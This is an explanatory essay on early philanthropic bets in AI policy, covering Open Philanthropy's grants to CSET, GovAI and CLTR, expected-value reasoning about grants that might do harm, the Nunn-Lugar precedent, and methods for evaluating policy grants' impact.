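# Large early bets in AI policy philanthropy: what they yielded and whether there should have been more

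## Who made the early bets, and why most funders held back

Philanthropy in artificial intelligence (AI) policy is private giving to people and institutions that study, advise on, or try to change how governments and companies handle AI. Before 2023 the largest funder of work on the risks of AI was Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco organisation that finds promising grants and recommends them to wealthy donors. It was cautious about policy because its staff could seldom tell which policies would make AI safer and which would make it more dangerous, and they gave money more slowly than they wished. They still made a few grants that were large or unusual for their time, including $55 million for a new think tank at Georgetown University in Washington.

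Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. When it announced the new name, it said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, and dated the start of its AI work to 2015, seven years before ChatGPT (Coefficient Giving, 2025). A footnote to Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) lists 37 grants since 2015 made at least partly for AI governance. The funder roughly estimated that 22 of them went almost wholly to governance. Most of the others supported organisations with several interests, where governance took a minor share.

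Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote that article and led the governance grantmaking, used "AI governance" broadly. It covered "local and global norms, policies, laws, processes, politics, and institutions" that affect what AI does to society, in companies as well as governments. Muehlhauser cared chiefly about transformative AI, meaning software that changes the course of the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition does not require a machine that thinks like a person. A few narrow systems would qualify if the United States and Russia used them to automate parts of their nuclear command and the automation accidentally caused a large war.

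Few people working on AI governance shared this focus, for reasons Muehlhauser thought understandable. The problems were speculative, lay beyond most organisations' planning horizons, and might be hard to forecast or solve until much later. Donors to other causes hesitate too. Coefficient Giving says philanthropy is well suited to fill gaps left by markets and governments, including many kinds of advocacy, whose benefits are spread so widely that they are hard to turn into money. But when it asks rich people why they don't give more to charity, they often say they doubt they can find outstanding projects. Coefficient Giving advises such people, so it has an interest in that explanation, but the explanation fits its own difficulties with AI policy well.

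### Goals that might do harm

Funders who want transformative AI to turn out well can pursue what Muehlhauser called intermediate goals, such as tighter regulation or a change in the speed of AI progress, which they expect to improve the long-run outcome. Muehlhauser found it hard to say which goals would have that effect. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might raise the risk by giving an advantage to developers in countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI progress might make politics less of a fight over fixed shares by speeding up economic growth, but it would leave less time to develop and test safeguards.

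Muehlhauser worried that a project could achieve its goal and still do harm. Not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm is called sign uncertainty, as distinct from not knowing how much good it would do. In a worked example that Open Philanthropy published, replacing a one-in-five chance of no effect with a one-in-five chance of serious harm halves the expected return on a $1 million grant.

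A funder has strategic clarity when it is confident enough about which intermediate goals are worth pursuing to spend large sums on them. In 2020 Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of such goals, because its expectations about their long-run effects kept changing. It did favour a few, such as better methods for establishing that an advanced AI system is safe, and wider awareness of how difficult that is.

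### Three bottlenecks

In 2021 Muehlhauser, writing in a personal capacity, explained why the money still moved so slowly. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant only if it expected enough benefit per dollar. Otherwise it preferred to spend the money on another cause or save it for a better opportunity. Too few governance grants had met that standard, and Muehlhauser attributed the shortage to three bottlenecks.

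One constraint was a shortage of people. Open Philanthropy's AI giving rested on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority. Muehlhauser guessed that a few thousand people would describe themselves as primarily longtermist. He started from roughly 6,500 active members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and from a survey in which 40 per cent of respondents put the long-term future first. Fewer still had the skills and interest for AI governance, so the great majority of the governance grants supported people who, as far as he knew, were not longtermists and might never have heard of longtermism.

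Funders often support people whose motives differ from their own, and this works if the funder knows what it wants them to achieve. Open Philanthropy mostly did not know, and this lack of strategic clarity was another bottleneck. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little agreement on which would do more good than harm. They also disagreed on more basic questions, including whether slower AI progress would reduce the risk at all, and whether anyone could make a broadly superhuman system built along existing lines that reliably held human values. Agreement may even have shrunk over the previous few years, partly because newcomers had brought new opinions. Muehlhauser did not require consensus before spending, since a funder can be confident where experts disagree. But he took the disagreement as evidence that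 the underlying questions were hard, and harder than those in pandemic preparedness, which Open Philanthropy also funded out of concern for the long term.

The natural remedy would be to pay for research into which goals are worth pursuing, but the remaining bottleneck Muehlhauser described is that such research is hard to delegate. How a researcher approaches a question depends on what the answer is for, and someone who is not thinking about the very long run will tend to approach it in a way that does not help a longtermist funder decide. In a minority of cases, spreading the information that the project would need or produce was also dangerous.

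These difficulties made one another worse. If its goals had been clear, Open Philanthropy could have funded capable people whatever their motives. If more people had shared its concern, it could have funded more of the research that might clarify those goals. And if it had known how to define that research as self-contained projects, ordinary academics could have done the work.

### Had anyone really tried?

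Muehlhauser cautioned that several people, himself included, had worked on strategic clarity for years without obvious gains. A reader who had helped governments with long-term decisions found this surprising and replied that hardly anyone had tried. The reader argued that serious work on intermediate goals would have produced lists of plausible goals, consensus-building exercises, scenario planning and tabletop exercises, but very little of this existed in public. When the reader asked researchers at several of the field's main institutions about gaps, they repeatedly said that nobody was doing such policy research and that some other organisation ought to. The reader also thought the task did not look especially hard by the standards of fields such as forestry or risk management, where long-range planning is routine. The reader proposed the goal of ensuring that people with influence over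 AI were well equipped to make good decisions when the time came. This goal led to concrete policies, such as setting clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI.

Muehlhauser agreed that not much of this work was going on at any given time. But he said a fair amount had accumulated in private over the years, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already lean towards its conclusions. Even the goal of making governments better informed lacked general support, although some doubters thought it unimportant rather than harmful.

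The reader had the stronger argument about effort. Private papers cannot create agreement among people who never see them, and a small number of them is weak evidence that a large, open research programme would have failed. Muehlhauser's reply does show that too little effort was only part of the problem, since even a goal as mild as well-equipped decision-makers met with objections. His remark about the doubters also matters for grantmaking, because a goal that may turn out to be unimportant is a much more acceptable gamble than one that may do harm.

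### What a funder can buy without knowing the right policy

Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, accepting that most grants would achieve little because a few large successes could make up for the rest. Its model in policy was a task force that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded in 1991, as the Soviet Union broke up. The task force's members, including the future defence secretary Ash Carter, wrote a report on the danger of losing control of Soviet nuclear weapons, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators introduced a bill that year, which Carter helped to draft, and by 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the case to show how much technology governance can achieve, without suggesting that AI resembles loose warheads. Credit for the programme is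 hard to assign. Nunn spoke of the report's "astounding effect", but according to Carter's later account, which Open Philanthropy quoted in a footnote, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme.

Hits-based giving can tolerate grants that achieve nothing, but it copes badly with grants that backfire. A funder in Open Philanthropy's position therefore has reason to fund policy capacity, meaning people, institutions, knowledge and contacts that will be useful later whatever the right policy turns out to be. Much of the early portfolio fits this description, including scholarships, career advice, research centres and briefings for officials. In 2021, Muehlhauser similarly advised individuals to build credibility and experience for a possible "AI crunch time", when governments and companies would make the most important decisions. He thought this period was most likely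 to begin between 2025 and 2060, if it came before 2100. Anyone who wanted experienced people in place for the early end of that range had to start several years ahead.

The table lists the bets that stand out, together with a later grant to one of the recipients.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55,000,000 over five years | Founding a think tank |
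| May 2020 | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Oxford | $450,000 | General support |
| First half of 2021 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), Britain, then called Alpenglow | $1,013,000, from Jaan Tallinn | General support |
| December 2021 | GovAI | $2,537,600 over two years | Field-building |
| January 2022 | Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, Washington | $2,869,940 | Training and placing 15 fellows |
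| August 2024 | CLTR | £4,000,000 (about $5.1 million) over three years | General support |

Only CSET's founding grant was large in money, at eight times the size of all the other pre-2023 grants in the table combined. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy called the sum large compared with its other individual grants and explained it partly by the long commitment that a new centre needs. Two further grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, brought the total to about $102 million. Muehlhauser investigated the founding grant, which also raised the worry that funding could do more harm than good, because CSET might draw attention to AI and so bring on regulation too early.

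Most grants in the field paid for research or teaching, but the policy fellowship placed people in offices that make policy or advise on it. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy committed just under $2.9 million to a cohort of 15, or about $191,000 a fellow. The money covered biosecurity as well as AI. The hosts it listed include a senator's office, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

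GovAI's grants were large only by the standards of a young academic field. They grew out of support for one political scientist, Allan Dafoe. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* records $299,320 for Dafoe's work in July 2017, and Open Philanthropy added about $430,000 in 2018, after he moved to Oxford. The $450,000 grant followed in 2020, and then the field-building grant, which Open Philanthropy intended for research and a "talent pipeline" of newcomers. The four grants total about $3.7 million, roughly a fifteenth of what CSET received at its founding.

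The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which connects British policymakers with academics who study long-term risks, got its early money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn gives through a process in which several advisers score the applicants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,013,000 for CLTR, the third-largest grant in that round and seven times the sum for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. That was a big bet by the standards of its field. The £4 million in Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support* came three years later, too late to count as an early bet.

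Anyone deciding on a grant of this kind, or judging one afterwards, needs to know what these early bets achieved compared with what would have happened without them, and whether funders should have made more. Good results alone would not show that they should have, because extra money would have gone to grants that fell just short of Open Philanthropy's bar, and those may have been worse prospects than the grants it chose.

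## Deciding on a policy grant that might do harm

Open Philanthropy judged policy grants by ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, which was harder to apply when it was unclear whether a grant would do more good than harm. Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that he faced this uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other work, such as its grants to machine-learning researchers for technical safety research.

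### What a chance of harm costs

The example in which a chance of harm halves a grant's expected return comes from a footnote to Open Philanthropy's 2020 article. Muehlhauser imagined a $1 million grant with a 60 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results gives the expected value:

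0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 a unit.

He then changed the odds to a 40 per cent chance of nothing, a 20 per cent chance of 100 units of harm and the same 40 per cent chance of 100 units of benefit:

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 a unit.

If a grant has a 40 per cent chance of doing great good and a 20 per cent chance of doing equally great harm, its expected return is half what it would be without the risk of harm, even though success is twice as likely as harm. Each percentage point of harm cancels a point of success, so the risk lowers the return as much as a drop in the chance of success from 40 to 20 per cent would.

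This affects long shots most, and Open Philanthropy specialised in them. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation for several years, explained that its "hits-based giving" meant supporting work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. Open Philanthropy considered a $1 million grant with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 premature deaths as promising as one certain to prevent 500. Karnofsky had in mind successes on the scale of the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crop yields, which helped to start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill.

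A funder can tolerate many failures because a grant that achieves nothing loses only the money. A grant that backfires can do far more damage, and other people bear it. Take a grant with a 10 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise no effect, which is worth 10 units. Adding a 5 per cent chance of equal harm halves its value, and a 10 per cent chance reduces it to zero. The same 5 per cent chance would reduce the value of Muehlhauser's grant, with its 40 per cent chance of success, by only an eighth.

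Karnofsky cautioned that he had chosen his examples for the size of their effect, whether or not the effect was good. One was the conservative legal movement in the United States, whose donors, by one scholar's account, profoundly changed how the legal profession operates. Readers will disagree about whether that change was a benefit. A funder that is good at producing large changes therefore needs a way to decide which ones it wants.

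Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, argue that harm may be as unevenly distributed as benefit. Many effective altruists believe that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones, and Kokotajlo and Oprea think the same reasons can support the view that the worst projects do orders of magnitude more harm than mildly bad ones. For instance, someone who takes on an important task may keep away a more competent person who would have succeeded, and the loss is then as great as the success would have been. This should worry a funder about to found the first large institution in a field. The argument means that a funder cannot judge a type of grant by its best examples, though it does not show that disasters are as common as triumphs.

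Possible losses like these can push a grant below a funder's minimum bar. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* explains how the bar works today, mainly for global health. The funder looks for about 2,000 units of benefit per dollar, where one unit is the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A near-certain return of 3,000 clears the bar, as does a 10 per cent chance of 30,000, which has the same expected value. But if the riskier grant also has a 5 per cent chance of an equally large loss, its expected return falls to 1,500 and the funder should turn it down. Uncertainty about whether AI governance grants would help or harm could therefore rule them out even if they did good on average, as long as it made them worse than the next best use of the money.

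The bar for a grant rises when the funder finds better opportunities and falls when it has more money to give. In 2020 Open Philanthropy was still working out what the bar should be for grants aimed at the long-term future, so it judged AI governance grants against a less exact standard than health grants.

The probabilities were guesses too. When Karnofsky looked for research on whether philanthropists' attempts to change policy repay their cost, he found case studies but no work covering a large number of attempts. A funder can instead consider the best and worst plausible outcomes, as Karnofsky proposed. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* adds that the worst case should be acceptable, and warns that its staff's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic. An expected value already includes the worst case, so a separate test for that case is useful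 only because the expected value may be wrong.

### Four kinds of grant that remained

Open Philanthropy did not respond to sign uncertainty by staying out of policy. It concentrated on four kinds of grant.

Open Philanthropy funded research on how AI might develop, which abilities could prove transformative, and which intermediate goals would help. It cited its GovAI grants as an example. It also supported research and advocacy for the few goals it already trusted, including two papers on how to gain confidence that advanced AI systems are safe and reliable. It helped build the institutions, professional networks and credentials that a young field lacks. It also paid for training and advice for governments and companies, especially on competition between great powers. These grants included the one to CSET and support for the Wilson Center, a Washington institution that ran AI seminars for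 congressional staff, officials and some members of Congress.

Some of these grants are safer than others. Research into goals reduces the uncertainty, but only if its conclusions persuade somebody. Work on better safety testing has few obvious ways to backfire. Field-building postpones the choice of policy. Advice to governments carries the most risk, because an official who asks an expert about military AI wants an answer, and the answer will favour some policy whether or not the funder has chosen one. Muehlhauser admitted to doubts even about the work he most admired. He listed research, newsletters, seminars and career guides that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, but added in a footnote that each had presumably done so by a very small amount, and that there was typically still some uncertainty about whether it had helped or harmed.

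Another reason to make grants before the goals were clear was what Open Philanthropy called "giving to learn". It had consistently found that the interest it showed in a cause, including its willingness to pay, strongly affected which opportunities it came across. A funder that stays out of a field until it knows what to support may never meet the people who could help it decide.

### The argument for capacity

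The case for field-building, and for much of the advisory work, is that capable people and institutions take years to develop. A funder that starts developing them only once it knows more about which policies are good will have them too late to be much use. On this view, it should pay for policy capacity now, before it has chosen a policy, and can direct that capacity toward good policies when it knows more.

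Experience elsewhere supports the claim about time. In 1991 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health funder, began a programme to reduce smoking. It paid for research, young researchers and a new campaigning organisation, and by 1993 it was spending about $20 million a year. Yet according to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* (2013), there does not seem to have been much progress towards its goals until after 1996. A funder can build some capacity faster, by hiring an analyst from a neighbouring field within months or by giving money to an existing think tank. Trust, such as a senator's confidence in a particular expert, takes longer.

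Policy capacity is less valuable when it is built late, because political openings are hard to predict. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt explained in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011) that an issue can stay off the agenda for decades and then return abruptly, so funders have to support quiet work on it while public attention is elsewhere. Advocacy groups and think tanks, for example, had settled the outlines of health care reform and given presidential candidates a workable plan before Congress passed it in 2010.

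Preparation does not guarantee success, however. Climate campaigners spent more than a decade preparing for a cap on carbon emissions, with help from Al Gore's Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Coefficient Giving reports that the advocacy it supported after COVID-19 for better pandemic preparedness had early momentum, but most of the proposed funding was never authorised.

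People who miss one chance to shape policy can still be useful later. After an attempt at American health reform failed in the early 1990s, those who had missed it had more than a decade to prepare for the next one. Latecomers can also help carry out and defend new laws. A funder that expects a single short "crunch time" for AI should therefore worry more about being late than one that expects repeated rounds of legislation.

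The claim that a funder can steer capacity later is the weakest part of the argument. People who spend years on a subject form opinions about it. Institutions acquire reputations, other donors, and officials who rely on them. A funder also can't keep a think tank silent until the funder has made up its mind, since the staff must publish to earn a reputation and officials want comments on bills already under consideration. For example, Open Philanthropy worried that CSET might bring on regulation too early.

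The funder's principles made its grants harder to steer. Karnofsky recommended backing strong leaders with few or no conditions, rather than paying unremarkable people to carry out the funder's plans. This is sensible, because the leader usually understands the subject better, and a think tank that took instructions from a donor would not deserve the trust that makes it useful. But the funder then depends on the grantee to change course when the evidence changes. It can influence the outcome mainly by choosing the leader and deciding whether to renew the grant.

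Teles and Schmitt think successful advocacy depends less on a fixed plan than on "strategic capacity", the ability to notice political change and adapt to it. But their examples are organisations like the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that applies one general principle to hundreds of situations, changing its tactics but not its aims. A funder that is unsure whether a policy is good needs an organisation that will change its aims, which is rarer. Before making the grant, the funder could ask whether the proposed leader has ever publicly abandoned a favoured policy.

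The argument also assumes that the funder will know more by the time the important decisions arrive. Muehlhauser hoped so, but several years of work had not clearly brought him closer.

### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show how much each assumption matters. The money spent on building capacity would otherwise have done 10 units of good elsewhere. There is an even chance that a policy window (a period when a government is ready to act) opens. The funder favours a policy that will do 100 units of good with probability p and 60 units of harm otherwise. By the time the window opens, the funder and its grantees know whether the policy will do good or harm. Capacity built only at that point is worth 25 units instead of 100.

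One option is to commit now, by paying for an organisation that will push the policy whatever anyone learns. The expected return is

0.5 × [100p − 60(1 − p)] − 10 = 80p − 40.

Another is to build steerable capacity. It costs the same, but the organisation drops the policy if it proves to be bad, so the harm disappears from the sum:

0.5 × 100p − 10 = 50p − 10.

A funder that waits spends money only if the window opens and the policy proves to be good. It then pays 10 units for something worth 25:

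0.5 × p × (25 − 10) = 7.5p.

| Choice | Expected return | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the policy now | 80p − 40 | −8 | 8 | 24 |
| Build steerable capacity now | 50p − 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Wait | 7.5p | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

Committing to the funder's favoured policy beats waiting only if p, the probability that the policy is good, is above about 0.55. Building steerable capacity beats waiting once p is above about 0.24, so it can be worth doing even when the funder thinks the policy is more likely to be bad than good.

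That result depends mainly on the assumption that the organisation will drop a bad policy. If it does so only half the time, the return on capacity becomes 65p − 25, and p must exceed about 0.43 before building is better than waiting. At p = 0.4 the funder would gain 1 unit by building and 3 by waiting. If the organisation never drops a bad policy, the funder has committed to the policy, perhaps without noticing.

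The assumed value of late capacity affects the result less. Doubling it to 50 units raises the threshold for building from 0.24 to only 0.33. At p = 0.6, late capacity would have to be worth about 77 units for waiting to be as good as building.

The size of the harm matters only if steering can fail. With perfect steering, capacity has the same return whether a bad policy would do 60 units of harm or 200. But if the organisation drops a bad policy only half the time and the harm is 200, capacity returns nothing at p = 0.6, while waiting still returns 4.5. Kokotajlo and Oprea's warning about extreme harms is most relevant to field-building in cases like this.

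The calculation understates the value of capacity because it leaves out the benefit of finding a better policy when the favoured one turns out badly. But it also overstates that value by assuming that the organisation has no effect on when the window opens. If a new group of experts draws attention to AI and legislators act before anyone knows what the law should contain, some of the harm will happen even if the experts never recommend a bad policy.

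### The Nunn-Lugar precedent

The Nunn-Lugar Act, which Muehlhauser held up as an inspiring success, is a useful test of the capacity argument because the foundations made their grants long before the policy. Carnegie started its Avoiding Nuclear War programme in 1983, eight years before the Soviet Union broke up. Carnegie Corporation (2012) says the programme was meant to fill gaps in knowledge about US–Soviet relations and nuclear policy. It paid for work on arms control, for links between the two countries and for American institutions in the field. MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution between 1984 and 1989. The last, of $5 million over five years, funded much of the research behind the idea of reducing nuclear dangers jointly with Moscow.

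The opening for an aid measure was brief. The historian Benjamin Soskis reconstructed the events in *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013) from memoirs, foundation reports and earlier studies. Senator Nunn first tried to pass a measure with Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, but they withdrew it in November 1991 after strong opposition. Six days later, Ash Carter gave Nunn and Lugar the briefing that Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, had arranged. Two days after that, Carter repeated it to 16 senators from both parties. The Senate passed a new version 86 to 8 before the end of the month.

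Soskis's evidence shows that several things besides Carter's report changed between the two attempts, so the failed measure is not the scientific control that some writers take it for. Lugar had joined, which made the proposal bipartisan, and its sponsors now presented it as national security instead of humanitarian aid. Soviet officials and analysts had also come to Washington to ask for help. Soskis concluded that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the report, but almost certainly not as fast. The Soviet Union was weeks from dissolution, so speed may have been much of what the foundations' money achieved.

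A former member of Carter's Harvard centre later said that Carter had not gone to the meeting to pitch a particular programme. Nunn was looking for ways to act on fears he already had, and he found several in the Harvard study. The former member also thought the ideas might never have reached the legislators without existing relationships. This supports the claims that capacity takes time to build and is worth less when it comes late. The grants remained useful after the vote because Carter joined the Clinton administration and took responsibility for the programme.

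The case is weaker evidence that funded experts can change direction. These experts adapted their work to a crisis that nobody had planned for in 1983, but they never had to give up their existing outlook, which events made more useful. The foundations had been promoting cooperation with the Soviet Union since at least the mid-1980s, and Nunn-Lugar was a cooperative programme.

A single success is also weak evidence of how often such patience works. Karnofsky acknowledged possible survivorship bias in his own list of philanthropic hits, and the same bias may apply here because nuclear experts who never got their opportunity would not appear in the story. There was also some dispute about whether the law did good. Soskis found a consensus that it was an enormous success, but a briefing from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, called it a wasteful and dangerous illusion.

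Muehlhauser drew only limited conclusions from the precedent. He disclaimed any likeness between AI and loose warheads, and said he was not using the precedent to argue that aggressive arms control for AI should be an urgent priority. He also accepted that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything in AI governance with as large an effect.

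## How to tell what a policy grant achieved

It took a historian's reconstruction to establish that private money had probably hastened the Nunn-Lugar Act. Few policy grants get that much attention afterwards. A funder or a critic can still learn a good deal by asking five questions in order:

1. What did the grantee produce?
2. Who used it?
3. Would the decision have come out differently, or later, without it?
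4. Would another funder have paid for the work?
5. Was the resulting policy good?

Evidence becomes scarcer further down the list, and many grant reports cover only the top. In *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* (2026), Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, describes a grantee that told one of his clients it had made 20 policy recommendations. When pressed, the grantee admitted that only a fifth of them had taken effect, even partially. Lewars complains that the grantee reported the recommendations but left out what became of them, though he does not say that a fifth is a bad rate.

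*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a forecasting exercise on AI safety projects, used a strict test of whether a project's work was used. Forecasters had to estimate whether a named outsider would rely on the work in a publicly documented action that took effort or carried risk. For the campaign group ControlAI, this meant a sitting parliamentarian signing a public statement. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, it meant a leading AI company or a government institute documenting its use of those tools in an official evaluation. Passing citations did not count. The test suits public work, but it would miss an official who changed course after a private briefing, so it probably underrates advisers who work privately.

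Government can use a grantee's work without being influenced by it. Lewars recalls an organisation proudly reporting that someone it had placed in government had written the memo on an AI safety decision for the National Security Council. About a week earlier, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite.

It is easy to forget to ask whether another funder would have paid, because a grantee has a strong incentive to tell each donor that its money was decisive. If another donor would have paid, the grant mainly freed that donor's money, and its real effect was whatever that donor funded instead. Useful evidence includes the grantee's applications to other funders and how long it had gone without money.

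Monitoring cannot show whether the resulting policy was good. Lewars accepts this, despite being impatient with the claim that policy work can't be measured. If reasonable people disagree about whether slowing AI development would help, a funder has to accept the risk of supporting a bad policy or argue that question separately.

### Ways of tracing influence

Evaluators cannot randomly assign think tanks to governments, and they disagree about how much they can learn from more objective evidence. A later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a debate in which Teles and Schmitt are the sceptics. They regard the evaluation of advocacy as "a form of trained judgment" and doubt that methods designed for delivering services can yield many best practices for politics. This is a fair warning against scorecards, but evaluators still need evidence on which to base their judgement,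 and three methods provide it.

Contribution analysis treats the grantee as one cause among several. ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 brief by the evaluator John Mayne, sets out six steps. The evaluator states the effect in question, then writes down how the work was supposed to produce it and what else might explain it. After gathering evidence on each link in that causal chain, the evaluator drafts an account of the grantee's part, looks for more evidence where the account is weak, and revises it. For a think tank, the evaluator might need separate evidence that an analyst published a proposal, an official read it, the official put it to a minister, and the minister adopted it. Mayne wrote the brief partly because evaluations often reported results without discussing whether the programme had caused them.

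People seldom apply contribution analysis in full. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), an evaluation consultancy's brief on using the method for advocacy, reports that the firm's own staff had not managed to complete all the steps or take them in order. When they asked an audience of evaluators whether anyone had, no one raised a hand. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *What Does Quality Contribution Analysis Look Like in Practice?* introduces newer guidance meant to make the method's use more rigorous and consistent. When a grant report mentions contribution analysis, it helps to check whether the evaluator seriously considered rival explanations, since that part is easy to skip.

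Process tracing, a method from political science, tests explanations of a single case by looking for the traces each should have left. Some traces are necessary but prove little. If a briefing changed a senator's mind, it must have come before the change. Other traces would be very surprising unless the explanation were true, such as an official's email asking the grantee to draft a clause that later appears in the law. Carter's help in drafting the Nunn-Lugar bill is strong evidence that he influenced it. The claim that there would have been no law without him is much weaker, since the senators already had a similar scheme.

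This method needs dated drafts, calendars, correspondence, and interviews with people who gain nothing by flattering the grantee. A lack of documents proves little either way when officials deliberate in secret, as they did over the 2022 chip export controls, the hardest case among the early bets.

Lewars suggests two cheaper checks: looking for a grantee's language in a bill, and telephoning congressional staff to ask how influential it was. In the best projects he has assessed, grantees could point to wording in an enacted law and show how it derived from their work. This is excellent evidence that legislators used the work, but weaker evidence that it changed what they decided, because a legislator who has already settled on a provision may borrow good wording that is already available.

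Researchers can evaluate fellowships and training courses by comparing accepted and rejected applicants. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, explains the method in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). Many programmes score their applicants and turn most of them away. People who just missed the cut-off should closely resemble those who just cleared it, so a sharp difference in their later careers probably comes from the programme. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. She would check who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, which researchers can often see from public profiles without a survey. The programmes already hold the scores but would need consent or another legal basis to use them in research.

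Cohorts are small, with the three programmes whose sizes Thomas-Walters gives taking between 12 and 60 people at a time, so a reliable study would probably have to pool several of them. The design also measures the effect only on borderline entrants. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs training camps, objected that such programmes exist mainly for their best few participants. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants were also the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but comparing borderline applicants can't test it.

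A changed career also doesn't prove that the field gained anything. The employer might otherwise have hired someone just as good, and only the employer can say whether that is so. Policy fellows can also hold government jobs without affecting what the government does, as in the case of the ignored memo. The method is even less useful for a grant like CSET's, because a funder has no group of nearly identical think tanks that it narrowly rejected.

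### Common errors

Counting reports or alumni as impact is the easiest mistake to spot, because the figure comes with no description of what followed. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, says that 25 per cent of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters found no definition of such a role and no indication of how many graduates the figure covers.

Relying on the grantee's own account is harder to avoid. An evaluation does this when every claim about what would have happened without the grant comes from the grantee or its alumni. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, was among the most transparent programmes that Thomas-Walters examined. Its survey had a 46 per cent response rate, and it combined "possibly" and "probably" answers when reporting what would not have happened without the programme. Thirty per cent of alumni said they would have taken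 part without a stipend. To Thomas-Walters, this suggested that MATS might be reporting its skill at choosing motivated people as the effect of its training.

Grantees can also claim too little. According to Lewars, Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that works on AI policy, has pointed out that claiming credit in public can destroy an organisation's most important relationships. Politicians like to think of their ideas as their own. An annual report that claims little is therefore poor evidence that the grantee had little influence, and the funder has to ask in private.

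Another error is to credit one actor with a decision that many people shaped. Signs of this include an account of a law that mentions only one outside adviser, or several organisations each describing the same law as their achievement. Those claims may all be honest, because if the law needed two briefings to pass, each adviser can truthfully claim to have made the difference. But if either briefing would have been enough, neither adviser changed the result alone. Dividing credit into shares that add up to 100 per cent hides this, so it is better to ask how much each grantee changed the odds of the law passing.

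If nobody can say how many attempts a grantee made, that is a sign that its successes were chosen in hindsight. Suppose a grantee pursues eight independent goals, each with a one-in-four chance. It has a 90 per cent chance of achieving at least one, and can then report only that one. Lewars therefore wants funder and grantee to agree in writing on a few targets, with a probability for each, before any money is paid, and to score them all every year, including the failures. A climate group he worked with in 2025 gave itself a 25 per cent chance of defending certain Department of Energy funding and a 65 per cent chance of seeing a bipartisan permitting bill pass. Over enough targets, comparing the probabilities with the results also shows whether the grantee is overconfident or is choosing goals it can hardly miss. The comparison does not show who caused a success, since the permitting bill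 might have passed anyway.

Admirers and critics can both make the mistake of judging a decision by its outcome. They are making it when they praise or blame a funder only for what happened and never consider what the funder knew at the time. One failure is very weak evidence about whether a long shot was a good bet. Suppose the funder had put the chance of success at 10 per cent and a critic had put it at 2 per cent. Failure was likely on both estimates, at 90 and 98 per cent, so it hardly helps to decide who was right. A success would be five times as likely on the funder's estimate as on the critic's, and would favour the funder to that degree, provided that nobody picked the grant for discussion because it had succeeded. The remedy is for funders to keep their original reasoning and forecasts and compare them with results across many grants. Even GiveWell, which Lewars considers the leader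 in rigour and transparency, began doing this systematically only in 2025. It found that some grants had done much better than GiveWell had predicted and others worse.

### Credit and sign: an illustration

The figures here are invented. Imagine a policy worth 1,000 units if it is good and −1,000 if it is bad. Giving a grantee 5 per cent of the credit means that its work raised the policy's chance of adoption by five percentage points. At 60:40 odds that the policy is good, the grantee's expected contribution is

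0.05 × [0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × (−1,000)] = 0.05 × 200 = 10 units.

| Odds that the policy is good | Expected value of the policy | With 5% of the credit | With 10% of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60:40 | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| 50:50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40:60 | −200 | −10 | −20 |

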